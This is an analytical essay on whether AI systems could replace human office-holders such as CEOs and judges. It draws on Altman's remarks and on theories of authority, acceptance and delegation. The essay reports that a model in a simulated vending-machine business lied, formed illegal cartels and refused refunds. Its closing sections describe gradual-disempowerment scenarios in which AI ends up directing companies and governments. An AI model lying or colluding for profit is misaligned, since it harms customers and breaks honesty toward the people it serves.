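# Could AI systems replace human office-holders? Capability, authority and the acceptance of AI directives

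## What it would mean for an AI to hold a human's post

Chief executives, judges and ministers hold offices, which are posts with recognised powers that outlast whoever occupies them. Office-holders make decisions that other people carry out. The idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system might take over such a post dates back to at least 2017, when Jack Ma of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba was predicting robot business leaders, as the organisation scholars Nick Butler and Sverre Spoelstra recall in Stuff's *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO* (2026). AI systems have since taken on a good deal of skilled office work, and at least one head of a large company now talks about handing over his own job.

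The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on 17 October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Altman said it would be to his shame if another big company got an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. Cowen assumed he meant parts of the company, perhaps the finance department, but Altman meant "the whole thing". He thought AIs might do 85 percent of the running of a sizeable division within a "small single-digit number of years", and he asked Cowen when he could give up his own job as chief executive.

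Cowen thought the chief executive's job was trickier because its public role keeps growing in importance. Altman answered that if he could pretend to be a politician, so could an AI. He then set that point aside and supposed that he would keep the public-facing work while the AI worked out what to do. He expected AI to be "pretty good pretty soon" at making the decisions. But he thought that society and the people inside the organisation might need much longer to get comfortable with this, since people trust other people more than an AI, "even if they shouldn't".

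Altman sells the technology he is making forecasts about, and his forecast has changed. Agarwal's *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he still described an AI as his intended successor. That month he also told a summit in New Delhi that a superintelligent system would at some point do the job better than any executive, according to JawaPos' *Sam Altman Prediksi Era Baru Korporasi* (2026). By July he was telling another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO" and that the world wants to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports that he also said in this interview that AIs "really deeply struggle" with a kind of judgement that people are good at. Infobae's *Sería una vergüenza si OpenAI no se convierte en la primera gran* (2026)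 adds that he said much of his work is daily conversation with staff and users, which an AI cannot yet replicate. By the summer, then, Altman was explaining his position both by what people will accept and by what the systems can do. The Next Web also pointed out that a message about irreplaceable humans suits him while his products are being blamed for job cuts.

### Doing the work and holding the post

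The conversation with Cowen runs three questions together, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether AI can do most of the tasks people do at work. Cowen's forecast add
resses this question. He expected billion-dollar companies consisting of two or three people and their AIs in about two and a half years. Such a company would have automated nearly everything but would still have a human chief executive.

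Another question is whether AI can do the tasks of one particular post. General ability does not settle this, because the post may depend heavily on the few things the system does badly. A system with less general ability could also do well in a post that depends mostly on its strengths. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, suggests that chief executives may be the easiest people to replace. His evidence is a test in which the research company Andon Labs had AI models run a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model Andon Labs had tested, but it also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. The result bears on whether a system can run a small business at a profit, which is a good part of what executives do but not obviously the part Cowen had in mind.

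The remaining question is whether an AI can hold the post. A law student might write a ruling in the same form as the judge's and with sounder reasoning, but it would not release anybody from prison, because the student does not hold the judge's office. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) calls what the student lacks "institutional authority". The term covers work whose output counts as valid or legitimate only if a human stands behind it. The paper distinguishes hard cases, in which law or regulation requires a human (a judge's ruling, an accountant's certification of financial statements), from soft ones, in which the audience expects a human (a teacher leading a class discussion, a chief executive presenting earnings to shareholders). Better models do not by themselves remove either kind of limit, though they may change what audiences expect.

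### Five parts of a chief executive's job

Some tasks in a human's post require only a good output, while others require people to recognise the authority of whoever produces it.

Analysing is the easiest part of a post to classify. A forecast of next quarter's sales is right or wrong regardless of who made it or whether anyone acknowledges their standing.

Deciding is mostly like this too. A system that picks the better of two factory sites has picked well. But the choice becomes the company's only if directors, banks and courts treat it as binding. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) quotes Sam Pasupalak, who runs the start-up Skyfall AI, describing a chief executive's job as making "hundreds of decisions every week with thousands of data points". On that description, nearly the whole job is analysing and deciding, and hardly any of it needs recognition. The description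 seems too narrow, as Altman's own experience illustrates.

Commanding means getting other people to act on a decision, which takes more than the formal power to make it. An AI system can word an order perfectly and still have nobody follow it. Sam Altman has the right to tell his researchers what to work on, but when Cowen asked how he chose what to assign to one well-known researcher, he said that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to work on. As president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he had no such right over the companies it backed, because it held only small stakes in them. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports his conclusion that "at best you can govern". OpenAI's board was entitled to fire Altman and did so in November 2023, but he had his job back five days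 later, as Forbes India's *Sam Altman* recounts.

Butler and Spoelstra argue that a chatbot cannot lead because it has no empathy or ethical judgement, but they grant that it could plausibly convince staff that it cares about them. If so, their objection doesn't rule out that people would follow its orders. Staff respond to what they see of a boss, and many human bosses have succeeded while only pretending to care. The objection is stronger when staff know that the concern is simulated and come to resent it.

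Cowen raised the task of representing the company, which means speaking for it to investors, governments and the public. Altman's answer, that an AI could also pretend to be a politician, treats this as a performance, which an AI may well be able to give. But listeners want more than fluency. A minister negotiating with a company wants to know that the speaker can commit the company and will still be bound by that commitment next year. That depends on whether the company and the minister both accept the speaker as the company's representative.

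Answering for results is the hardest part to hand over. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, a court can punish one, and the press can ruin one's reputation. An AI system can explain what went wrong, possibly more honestly than an executive would, but it has no salary, liberty or standing to lose in any ordinary sense. If a real company's AI formed a cartel like those in the vending machine test, regulators and customers would look for a person or a firm to hold responsible, and would not accept blaming the model. So recognition alone might not be enough. People would also have to agree that somebody else, such as the board or the system's developer, answers for the AI's decisions.

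None of this shows how much each part of the job is worth. If most of a chief executive's value lies in analysing and deciding, a company could get most of the benefit of an AI chief executive by giving an AI that work and keeping a human for the rest. Altman has suggested a plan like this, in which he would stay on as the public face.

### Four degrees of replacement

"An AI runs the company" can therefore describe quite different arrangements.

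In the mildest arrangement, the AI is an **adviser**. It makes a recommendation, and a person who is free to ignore it decides. In a pilot project in the courts of the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, software analyses similar past cases and recommends a sentencing range to the judge, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). The same paper notes that Estonia's justice ministry had to publicly deny misleading news reports that it was building a "robot judge".

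With a **human front**, a person holds the post and announces decisions that an AI system has in effect made. Butler and Spoelstra call this the reversal of the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton of 1770 with a human player hidden in its cabinet. The person need not be a celebrity, and the arrangement need not be secret. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, found a more ordinary case in finance, where the system made the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers.

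The line between an adviser and a human front is blurry. It depends on how often the person overrides the system's recommendations, which a job description won't show. A judge who adopts the recommended range in every case may have become a front without any rule having changed, or may simply agree with the software. Telling which is true would require looking at cases in which the software was wrong.

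Some systems have **working authority without the title**. They issue instructions directly to people who know the source, and no human remakes the decision in between. According to PYMNTS, Skyfall plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would sign the acquisition documents, set up the banking and file the taxes. The company wants to double revenue within six months and promises to publish its failures too. A business of that size probably has few staff, so even a clear success would be better evidence that an AI can make decisions than that it can direct people. *From Tool to Agent* has examples in which more people take the instructions. In its cases of AI as a manager, employers had adopted the system as part of the workflow, where it replaced or limited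 manual ways of working. One worker said the remaining supervision was a person who came by once a week to check that staff were following the system.

In the last case, the system holds **the office itself** and is recognised as the holder. Its decisions count because it made them, and its powers would pass to a successor if the owners replaced it. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, and Dictador, a Polish drinks company, have each given a robot or virtual figure the title of chief executive. Butler and Spoelstra think these were probably publicity stunts, and a title is easy to award. To hold the office, a system would need to have the recognised powers and make the actual decisions.

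A system can move from one of these positions to another without getting any better at its work. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes more generally that a company can increase a system's influence by changing its rules, while the system's technical capabilities stay the same. The paper adds that such rules can give machine outputs authority, although the system doesn't hold authority as a person in a role does. This closely describes working authority without the title, but leaves open whether anything would be missing if the system were also given the title.

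### Acceptance as the limit

Three terms are needed to state Altman's original position precisely.

A *directive* is an instruction that others expect its recipient to carry out. A café manager gives a directive by telling a barista to clean the coffee machine before closing. If a customer suggests cleaning it, that is advice, which the barista can ignore.

*Acceptance* is the willingness of the people who receive a directive to carry it out, measured by what they do. A bus driver who follows a diversion her depot has ordered has accepted it, even if she thinks it is idiotic and complains the whole way.

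*Legitimacy* is the judgement that an office-holder is entitled to issue directives. Train passengers will show their tickets to the conductor but not to another passenger, because they judge that only the conductor is entitled to ask.

Acceptance and legitimacy often go together, but one can exist without the other. The bus driver might believe that the depot has no right to change her route and still drive the new one because she needs the wages. People can also accept an authority, or consider it legitimate, without liking it. When Altman says that people don't want an AI chief executive, he is reporting a preference, and many people who would rather not have their current human boss still go to work.

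Altman's position in October 2025, then, is that acceptance, not capability, is the binding constraint on AI systems taking over offices. Capability here means how good a system's decisions are when judged on their content alone. A constraint is binding if loosening it would change the outcome while loosening the others would not. If the claim is right, AI systems would gain no offices if next year's models made much better decisions but nobody became more willing to follow them. They would start taking posts, however, if staff, investors and the public began to carry out an AI's directives as readily as a person's, even if the models stayed as they are.

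The claim can fail in more than one way. AI systems may not yet be good enough at the tasks of a given post, in which case people's willingness to follow them would make no difference. The law may require a human even where the system is capable and everyone would obey it. Or two limits may apply at once, so that removing only one has no effect. Altman's remarks of July 2026 cite both people's unwillingness and poor machine judgement, so they fit this last possibility better than they fit his earlier view. The answer may also differ between posts, because the losing side has to obey a judge, while the head of a two-person company has hardly anyone to command.

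## Why people follow instructions: theories of authority

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell telephone company for about two decades, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it. Rantakari (2018), in *Simon Says?*, quotes the central sentence, in which Barnard wrote that the decision about an order's authority "lies with persons to whom it is addressed". On this view, a manager whom everybody ignores has no authority, despite having the title. Barnard was explaining why people obey, not who has a right to command.

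Chester Barnard thought that people accept an order only when they understand it, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, believe that it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are mentally and physically able to carry it out.

Suppose a supermarket puts an AI system in charge of its night shift, and the system tells a shelf-stacker to throw away a pallet of yoghurt that looks fine.

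She will probably understand the order. Current systems write clear sentences, and she can ask the same question five times without annoying anyone.

It is less obvious to her that the order fits the shop's purpose, since a supermarket exists to sell food. She has to believe there is a reason, such as a recall by the supplier. The system can give one, but she may have no way to check it. In *From Tool to Agent*, workers under AI managers found breakdowns hard to resolve because they could not fully see or shape the logic they had to follow. The systems had also displaced the conversations in which people used to learn the job and correct mistakes.

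Her own interests depend on who takes the blame if the yoghurt was good. With a human manager, she can say who told her to do it. An AI manager leaves a written log, which could protect her better than a human manager's memory, but only if the company accepts "the system told me to" as an excuse.

Workers may be unable to carry out an instruction, such as one to move a half-tonne pallet when the forklift is broken. A manager on the shop floor would have noticed the problem, but an AI system has only the information that its sensors and the staff provide.

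Only some of Barnard's conditions fall on the acceptance side of Altman's distinction. Better AI systems could give clearer and more feasible orders, but they would not so easily change what a worker believes about the purpose of an order or about what will happen to her if she obeys.

Barnard argued that each person has a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders that they follow without consciously questioning them, so workers do not go through this list every time. The shelf-stacker will refill the cereal aisle without questioning the order. An order to bin good yoghurt is near the edge of her zone, and an order to search a colleague's locker is probably outside it. The more the rewards of the job exceed its burdens, the wider the zone, so someone who barely finds the job worth having will accept few orders.

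If people find it unpleasant to work for a machine, Barnard's theory predicts a narrower zone of indifference and suggests paying them more as a remedy. The evidence on unpleasantness is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in which people performed about equally well under AI and human managers and reported similar motivation and fairness. The same review covers five preregistered studies, some using a live manager built on the early language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions. These findings are compatible because people can feel worse and still work just as well, and because an online task gives them little status to lose.

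Barnard also distinguished the authority of a position from the authority that comes from outstanding ability. People attribute the first kind to whoever holds a superior post, largely regardless of ability. Someone who has both can get people to accept orders far outside their usual zone. An AI system with an excellent record might earn the second kind without any title. This complicates Altman's contrast between what systems can do and what people will accept, because visible skill is one reason people accept orders. But skill isn't enough, because in the version of the idea that Rantakari takes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, subordinates suspend their own judgement when they are confident in both the superior's decisions and motives.

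### Agreeing to orders in advance

Simon built on Barnard's work and called the zone of indifference the *zone of acceptance*. He later gave an economic reason for having one in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951), which compares two contracts. In a sales contract, the parties fix the task and the price at the start. In an employment contract, the worker takes a wage and agrees to do whichever task the employer later picks from an agreed set.

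A made-up example shows why both sides might prefer employment. A shop owner needs help on Saturday, either at the till or unpacking deliveries. The two are equally likely, and he won't know which he needs until the day. The task he needs is worth £200 to him and the other £100. The worker would do the till for £80 and the unpacking for £90.

If the owner and the worker agree now that she will do the till work, he gets an expected £150 of value and pays at least £80, which leaves £70 for the two of them to share. If she agrees instead to do whichever of the two tasks he later chooses, he gets £200 of value every time. She expects to do each task half the time, so she wants at least £85, which leaves £115 to share. The extra £45 comes from letting him choose after he knows the facts.

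The same reasoning explains why the employer's authority is limited. Suppose that cleaning the drains is worth £210 to him on any Saturday, and that the worker wouldn't do it for less than £300. Once her wage is fixed, he gains most by having her clean the drains every week. She can foresee this, so she would demand £300 if drain cleaning were among the tasks he could assign. Since that is more than the work is worth to him, they both do better by leaving it out.

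The boss in this example doesn't have to be human. The owner could let software make the Saturday choice, and the numbers would stay the same. If the software predicted deliveries better than he does, the gain from employment would grow. The worker cares about which tasks the software will pick and how often. If she can't predict this, she will want a higher wage or a shorter list of tasks. Someone also has to promise the wage and have the money to pay it, but the company can do that while the software gives the orders.

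Simon's model describes the bargain between worker and boss but assumes that the worker keeps her side of it. Later economists dropped that assumption. In *Disobedience and Authority*, Zabojnik (2010) starts from the premise that a boss needs both the information to give an order and a worker willing to follow it. In his model, workers get more say when they are costly to replace or don't mind looking for another job, even if they know no more than the boss does. Warehouse staff in a recession might therefore be more willing to follow an AI manager's orders than software engineers in a boom, even if the AI is equally good at managing both.

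*Simon says?* (Rantakari, 2025) models authority without formal contracts, so people obey only because the relationship is worth keeping. The main advantage of authority in the model is that a superior who evaluates both people's tasks can pass on an instruction while withholding information that the subordinate might exploit. The main disadvantage is that the superior is tempted to abuse the subordinate's ignorance.

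An AI manager could be very good at processing information. Whether it would exploit people who lack that information depends on how its developer trained it and what its owner wants from it. Staff who had read about the model that lied for profit in the vending machine test would have reason to check their instructions, and they would then lose much of the benefit of having a boss.

### Weber's three grounds of legitimacy

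The explanations so far rest mainly on what workers gain by obeying. The German sociologist Max Weber asked why people believe a ruler is entitled to obedience. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death, he described three grounds. People may obey because things have always been done that way, as with a hereditary king. They may be devoted to someone, such as a prophet or a war hero, who they think has extraordinary gifts, which Weber called charisma. Or they may believe in a system of rules and obey whoever holds an office under those rules.

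Tradition is the least promising basis for a machine's authority because no AI system has a long history of ruling. However, people who grew up taking orders from one might come to see this as normal.

An AI system could have charismatic authority, because this kind of authority depends on what followers believe about the leader, and some people could come to believe that a system has extraordinary gifts. But Weber thought charismatic leaders had to keep proving themselves, so a system that owed its position to a reputation for brilliance could lose that position after one conspicuous mistake.

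Rule-bound office is the strongest candidate for replacement by AI. In Weber's account, people owe obedience to the impersonal order, and to the official only within the limits of the office. The ideal official decides without anger or favour. Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more fully the more it is "dehumanised", meaning that personal feeling is removed from official business. He noted that people angrily rejected the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in files and fees and hands out a verdict, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice system would come fairly close to it.

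Giving this kind of authority to an AI system raises two difficulties. First, an official's decision is supposed to follow from the rules in a way that others can check. A language model can write reasons that cite the right rules, but those may not be what produced its decision. Second, staff may have no part in working out what needs to be done. In 1926 the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett proposed taking the personality out of orders by having everyone concerned study the situation together and then do what it required. An order from an AI system is impersonal, but it meets only half of her proposal if staff were not involved in studying the situation.

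The other difficulty is that Weber thought the head of a bureaucracy is never purely a bureaucrat, because someone has to set the aims that the officials serve. His third ground therefore suits an AI tax inspector, and perhaps an AI judge in routine cases, better than an AI minister or chief executive.

### Obeying because others obey

The philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people can govern so many. He wrote in 1741 that because the governed are always stronger, their rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. Game theorists have made this idea more precise by treating what each person expects everyone else to do as an important part of opinion.

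Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, begin by observing that passing a law changes nobody's physical powers. A thief can still take a bicycle, and a jailer can still open a cell. They call a law "cheap talk", meaning words that don't directly change anyone's payoffs. A law works when people expect others to act on it. Basu, in *The republic of beliefs*, also ties the power of law to people's beliefs and expectations, and discusses the common complaint in developing countries that laws look good on paper but nobody implements them.

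People sometimes ignore laws that are in force and follow laws that are not. Mailath and colleagues use an example of each. Connecticut banned the sale and use of contraceptives for many years, but merchants sold them openly. Mexican law lost its formal force in California when the United States took the territory from Mexico, but people went on applying it for a long time. A robot with a chief executive's title and no say in the company resembles the Connecticut law. Scheduling software that everybody follows, although it was never given an office, is more like Mexican law in California.

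Under their definition, a person has authority over a set of outcomes if, for each outcome, the person can send a message that makes everybody do their part in it, whatever the others privately know and whatever anyone else says. The definition does not mention payoffs, rationality or a right to command, and a machine could satisfy it as easily as a person.

Who ends up with this authority can be arbitrary. Suppose three friends want to eat together and each has a favourite restaurant. Each friend gets 3 points if the group meets at that friend's first choice, 2 for the second, 1 for the last, and none if the group fails to meet. If everyone expects the group to go where Ana suggests, each of them does best by going there. The same would be true if they expected to follow either of the other two, so the payoffs do not determine who leads.

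Something else has to make one candidate stand out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, and Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* explains the foundations of political institutions as a way of selecting one. For an AI manager, an announcement by the board might be enough. But people also bring expectations from other settings. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that it is appropriate for a boss to give orders to an employee but not the reverse, and ask which of these norms carry over to AI systems in similar roles. Most people have used chatbots as assistants that take orders, and an AI boss may have to overcome that habit before anyone considers the quality of its decisions.

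Better judgement can help decide who leads. Mailath and colleagues model three people who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each person has a better than even chance of knowing which action is best. When two vote for the wrong action and the third for the right one, the group starts following the third person. It returns to majority voting when that person is wrong and the other two are right.

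In the long run, the time the group spends following any one member is proportional to the square of that member's odds of being right, and the time it spends voting is proportional to the product of all three members' odds. Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and two people are each right 60 percent of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). The group then follows the AI about 77 percent of the time. If all three members are right 60 percent of the time, the group still follows one member or another two thirds of the time, although voting would get more decisions right.

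In this model, greater capability eventually brings more acceptance, but the group finds out after every round which action was best. A company learns quickly whether a sales forecast was right, but it may wait years to learn whether a merger was a good decision. Nobody may ever know whether a prison sentence was the right length.

Leaders can also lose authority by using it. During the Second World War the US Supreme Court could have ruled the internment of Japanese Americans unconstitutional, but Mailath and colleagues suggest that the government might well have ignored the ruling and the court would have lost authority. *Sources of authority*, a further paper by Mailath, Postlewaite and Morris, studies the resulting trade-off between making good recommendations and making ones that people follow. An AI manager that always gave the order that would be best if everyone obeyed could lose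 its authority in a few months. A more capable one would consider what its staff will actually do, though that might mean giving some worse orders.

### Ten employees and a new manager

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model in 1978 that shows how much can depend on one person's expectations. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to ten employees deciding whether to follow a new AI manager. Each employee has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already be following the manager before that employee joins in.

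Suppose ten colleagues will each follow a manager once a certain number of the others do, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Ana, whose threshold is 0, follows the manager straight away. Ben, whose threshold is 1, follows because Ana has. That gives Carla the two she needs, and so on until all ten are following.

If Ben's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, Ana still follows as before. Ben and Carla are now both waiting for a second follower, so nobody else joins her. The AI manager is exactly as good as before, but it has one follower instead of ten. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a staff survey would hardly detect the difference between the two offices.

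Collapse works a little differently. If all ten are already following, raising Ben's threshold to 2 has no effect, because he sees nine colleagues following. But suppose he refuses outright, perhaps after an order that humiliated him. The employee who needs nine others now has only eight and stops. The one who needs eight then has seven and stops too. This continues until only Ana still follows.

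The way a company introduces the system therefore matters a good deal. If it invites staff to try out the AI manager, it relies on the chain that starts with Ana. If it switches everyone over on Monday morning, all ten start out following, and enough others are following for each of them to continue. The employers in *From Tool to Agent* seem to have benefited from something like this. Workers had to justify departing from the system more than following it, and one said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A senior human who visibly follows the system can also help. If that person joins the group as an eleventh member with a threshold of 0, everyone ends up following even if Ben's threshold is 2.

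Real thresholds are not fixed. Good decisions by the system would probably lower them over time, as would higher pay. But people sometimes respond differently to identical behaviour when they learn it comes from a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players were told they were bots. Cooperating with an equal isn't the same as obeying a boss, but learning that a manager is a machine might similarly raise some employees' thresholds.

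### Pay, dismissal and force

Critics of Barnard have complained that he describes power as if it came from below, when executives often use it to control the people under them. People obey because they need the wages, fear dismissal or, where the state is involved, face force, whatever they think of the person giving the orders. On this view, an AI chief executive needs control of the payroll and the power to fire people, and its owners can ignore what the staff think of it.

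*The Concept of Authority* finds Barnard's insistence on consent hard to reconcile with the fact that superiors have the last word, and tries to resolve this with Simon's zone of acceptance. Different considerations apply at the edge of the zone and inside it, so coercion and consent can coexist. The shelf-stacker may think about dismissal when the system tells her to search a locker, but not when it tells her to refill the cereal.

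But the economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted by Rantakari, argued in 1974 that employees follow instructions and citizens obey the law far more than the available punishments can explain. He thought people obey because they expect others to obey.

The people who apply the sanctions must also obey. Mailath and colleagues describe an elderly Mafia don, too frail to hurt anyone, who orders an underling to kill an informer. The underling obeys because he expects other members to kill him if he refuses, and they would do so because of what they expect from one another. Hume made a similar point about the sultan of Egypt, who could force his subjects to act against their will but needed his own soldiers to be willing to follow him. If an AI chief executive fires someone, a payroll clerk has to stop the wages and a guard has to turn the person away at the door.

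An AI chief executive could depend less on the obedience of clerks and guards than a sultan did, because software can already stop a salary, cancel a door pass and close an email account. It would still need a bank to honour its payments, a court to uphold its dismissals and owners willing to leave it switched on. In a heavily automated company, acceptance by banks, courts and owners may matter more than acceptance by staff.

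## When acceptance, not capability, is the binding constraint: the economic argument

Altman's claim about acceptance could be true even of an AI system that makes far better decisions than a person. To see how, suppose an office-holder's value equals the average quality of their decisions multiplied by the share of their directives that people carry out. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

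In a hypothetical company, each decision gets a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best anyone could have made. A human chief executive averages 60 and her staff carry out 90 percent of her directives, so her effective score is 54. An AI system averages 90, but staff carry out only half of its directives, so its effective score is 45. The company does better with the human, although her decisions are much worse.

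In this example acceptance is the binding constraint. If the developer improved the AI until every decision was perfect, it would be worth 50, still less than her 54. But without any improvement, the AI would be worth more than she is if staff carried out more than 60 percent of its directives.

Acceptance matters more than quality in this example because quality has a ceiling. A 10 percent improvement in either raises the total by 10 percent, but the AI has only 10 points of quality left to gain, while it could double its acceptance. The argument therefore holds only if human office-holders already come fairly close to the best possible decisions. If the human chief executive averaged less than about 56, a perfect AI would beat her even though staff ignored half of its directives. It is hard to say where real chief executives fall on this scale, because nobody can list the better decisions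 they might have made.

The arithmetic also treats an ignored directive as worth nothing, which is not always right. A company benefits when staff ignore an order to ship a faulty product. If they carry out only half of a plan to change suppliers, the company may end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

### Putting a person in front

The company could also use a human front, keeping the human chief executive in her post while the AI makes most of the decisions. Suppose she overrides one AI decision in five with her own choice, worth 60 on average. The decisions then average 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. If staff still carry out 90 percent of what she announces, the arrangement is worth 75.6, much more than the AI or the chief executive alone.

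If she never overrode the AI, the total would be 81, so her overrides lower the company's total by 5.4 points. They would help if she could tell which decisions were bad. If the AI's average of 90 came from roughly four perfect decisions for every one worth 50, and she replaced only the ones worth 50, the total would rise to 82.8.

This arrangement becomes more valuable as the AI's decisions improve. Because limited acceptance keeps the AI out of office, Altman could be right about who holds the post even if the AI makes most of the decisions.

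All this assumes that staff keep following the human after they learn that her decisions come from an AI. They don't have to follow every directive, since the arrangement beats the human alone as long as they carry out more than about 64 percent of them.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had a theory of this kind of arrangement well before Altman talked about an AI chief executive. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

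In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, and at first neither knows which are any good. Each puts some effort into finding out. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. She could refuse, but at least one of the other projects would be a disaster and she can't tell which. So she approves his recommendation if their interests are close enough that his favourite also benefits her.

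Suppose a minister has time to understand 10 files in every 100, and an AI adviser finds a workable answer for 95 percent of all files. She decides those 10 herself and follows the AI's recommendation on about 85 of the other 90, and nothing happens on the rest. She keeps all her formal powers, but the AI has real authority over most of her department because it is better informed than she is.

In the same model, this is likely to happen when a superior has too many subordinates to study each one's proposals, or must decide too urgently to do so. An AI system could make both problems worse, since it can produce a hundred proposals in a morning. The economist Joshua Gans applied this idea to machines in his slides for the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He asked what happens if people's judgement gets worse as they monitor more kinds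 of situation, and used the phrase "real machine authority".

People who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, which gives the boss a reason to hold back. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior benefits from taking on more subordinates than she can supervise well, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable. Overruling an AI system doesn't reduce its effort, so its superior can interfere as much as she likes, though she may lack the time or knowledge to do so usefully.

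The superior might also let the system act first and step in afterwards. Aghion and Tirole consider a version in which the subordinate needs no approval but the superior can stop a project later at some cost, much as a legislature can impeach a president. She does so only when stopping the project saves more than it costs. A board that let an AI run the company but kept the right to switch it off would be in this position, and that right would be worth little if the board noticed the harm too late.

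David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects something similar in politics. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He didn't think this was necessarily bad in the short run, because politicians who used AI would be more effective and voters might feel better represented.

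### How a better AI can make people try less

The human front in the example was alert enough to reconsider one decision in five. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that she would be that alert. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a company that must give the final say to either its manager or its AI. The AI looks for the option that is best for the company, while the manager looks for the one she likes best, which takes effort. Whoever lacks the final say reports what they have found, and the decision-maker falls back on that report if their own search fails.

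Suppose, for illustration, that the best option is worth 100 to the company and the manager's favourite is worth 90. She benefits half as much from the company's best option as from her own favourite. The AI finds the best option half the time. Each extra bit of searching takes her more effort than the last, and the effort rises at a rate that would, without the AI, lead her to search until she was certain to succeed.

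If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI fails, so she puts in less effort and succeeds half the time. The company gets 72.5 on average. If she has the final say, she succeeds three quarters of the time and the company gets 80. If the company has no AI, she always finds her favourite and the company gets 90.

With these numbers, the AI isn't worth having until it finds the best option about 89 percent of the time, and at that point it should make the final decision. The result is extreme because the manager's effort responds so strongly to the AI, and a more conscientious manager would make a mediocre AI more useful. But in Athey and colleagues' model, the manager always has less reason to study a decision herself as the AI improves, and they worry that she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

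They conclude from this that a company might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could have, so that its staff stay alert. It might even choose a biased one whose recommendations the manager dislikes, because she would then work harder to avoid having to use them.

In this model, a company may keep a human chief executive even if every employee would happily obey an AI, because she knows things the AI doesn't and would stop finding them out if she lost the final say. The fact that people still hold nearly all offices is therefore weaker evidence for Altman's claim than it looks.

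### Followers that are machines

So far, every directive has gone to a person. Suppose now that some go to software and robots, which carry out every directive they receive, regardless of who gave it. Let *h* be the share that still goes to people. The AI loses half of that share, so it is worth 90 × (1 − 0.5*h*). The human loses a tenth of it, so she is worth 60 × (1 − 0.1*h*).

The AI is worth more than the human when *h* is below about 0.77, that is, once the company has automated about a quarter of the directives. If half of the directives go to machines, the AI is worth 67.5 and the human 57. People are as reluctant to follow the AI as they were before, but the company needs fewer of them, so their reluctance no longer decides who should have the post.

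This counts every directive equally, but some people are harder to do without than others. If one person must approve every payment, the company may still depend on that person after it has automated everything else. AI systems also don't carry out every directive, because developers train them to refuse some requests. A company that uses AI systems to carry out directives depends less on what its staff will accept and more on what the developer allows.

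*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how a company might reach this point. Drago and Laine expect large office-based companies to stop hiring junior staff first, because AI systems will do the same work for less. Layoffs then move up the hierarchy until only the top executives are left, directing many AI agents. Eventually some boards decide that the AI systems would manage the company better without the executives. By the time an AI becomes chief executive, the staff have already gone, so hardly anyone is left who could refuse its orders.

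Drago and Laine call the final step their most speculative. They think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years. Their argument also relies on competition to push companies through these steps, and some companies face little of it. But if events happened in this order, staff acceptance would be only a temporary limit, even if nobody ever changed their mind about AI bosses.

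A similar argument applies to governments. An army of machines would free a ruler like Hume's sultan from the need for willing soldiers. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that capable AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between the owners of capital and their workers, and with it the elite's reason to support public education or democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

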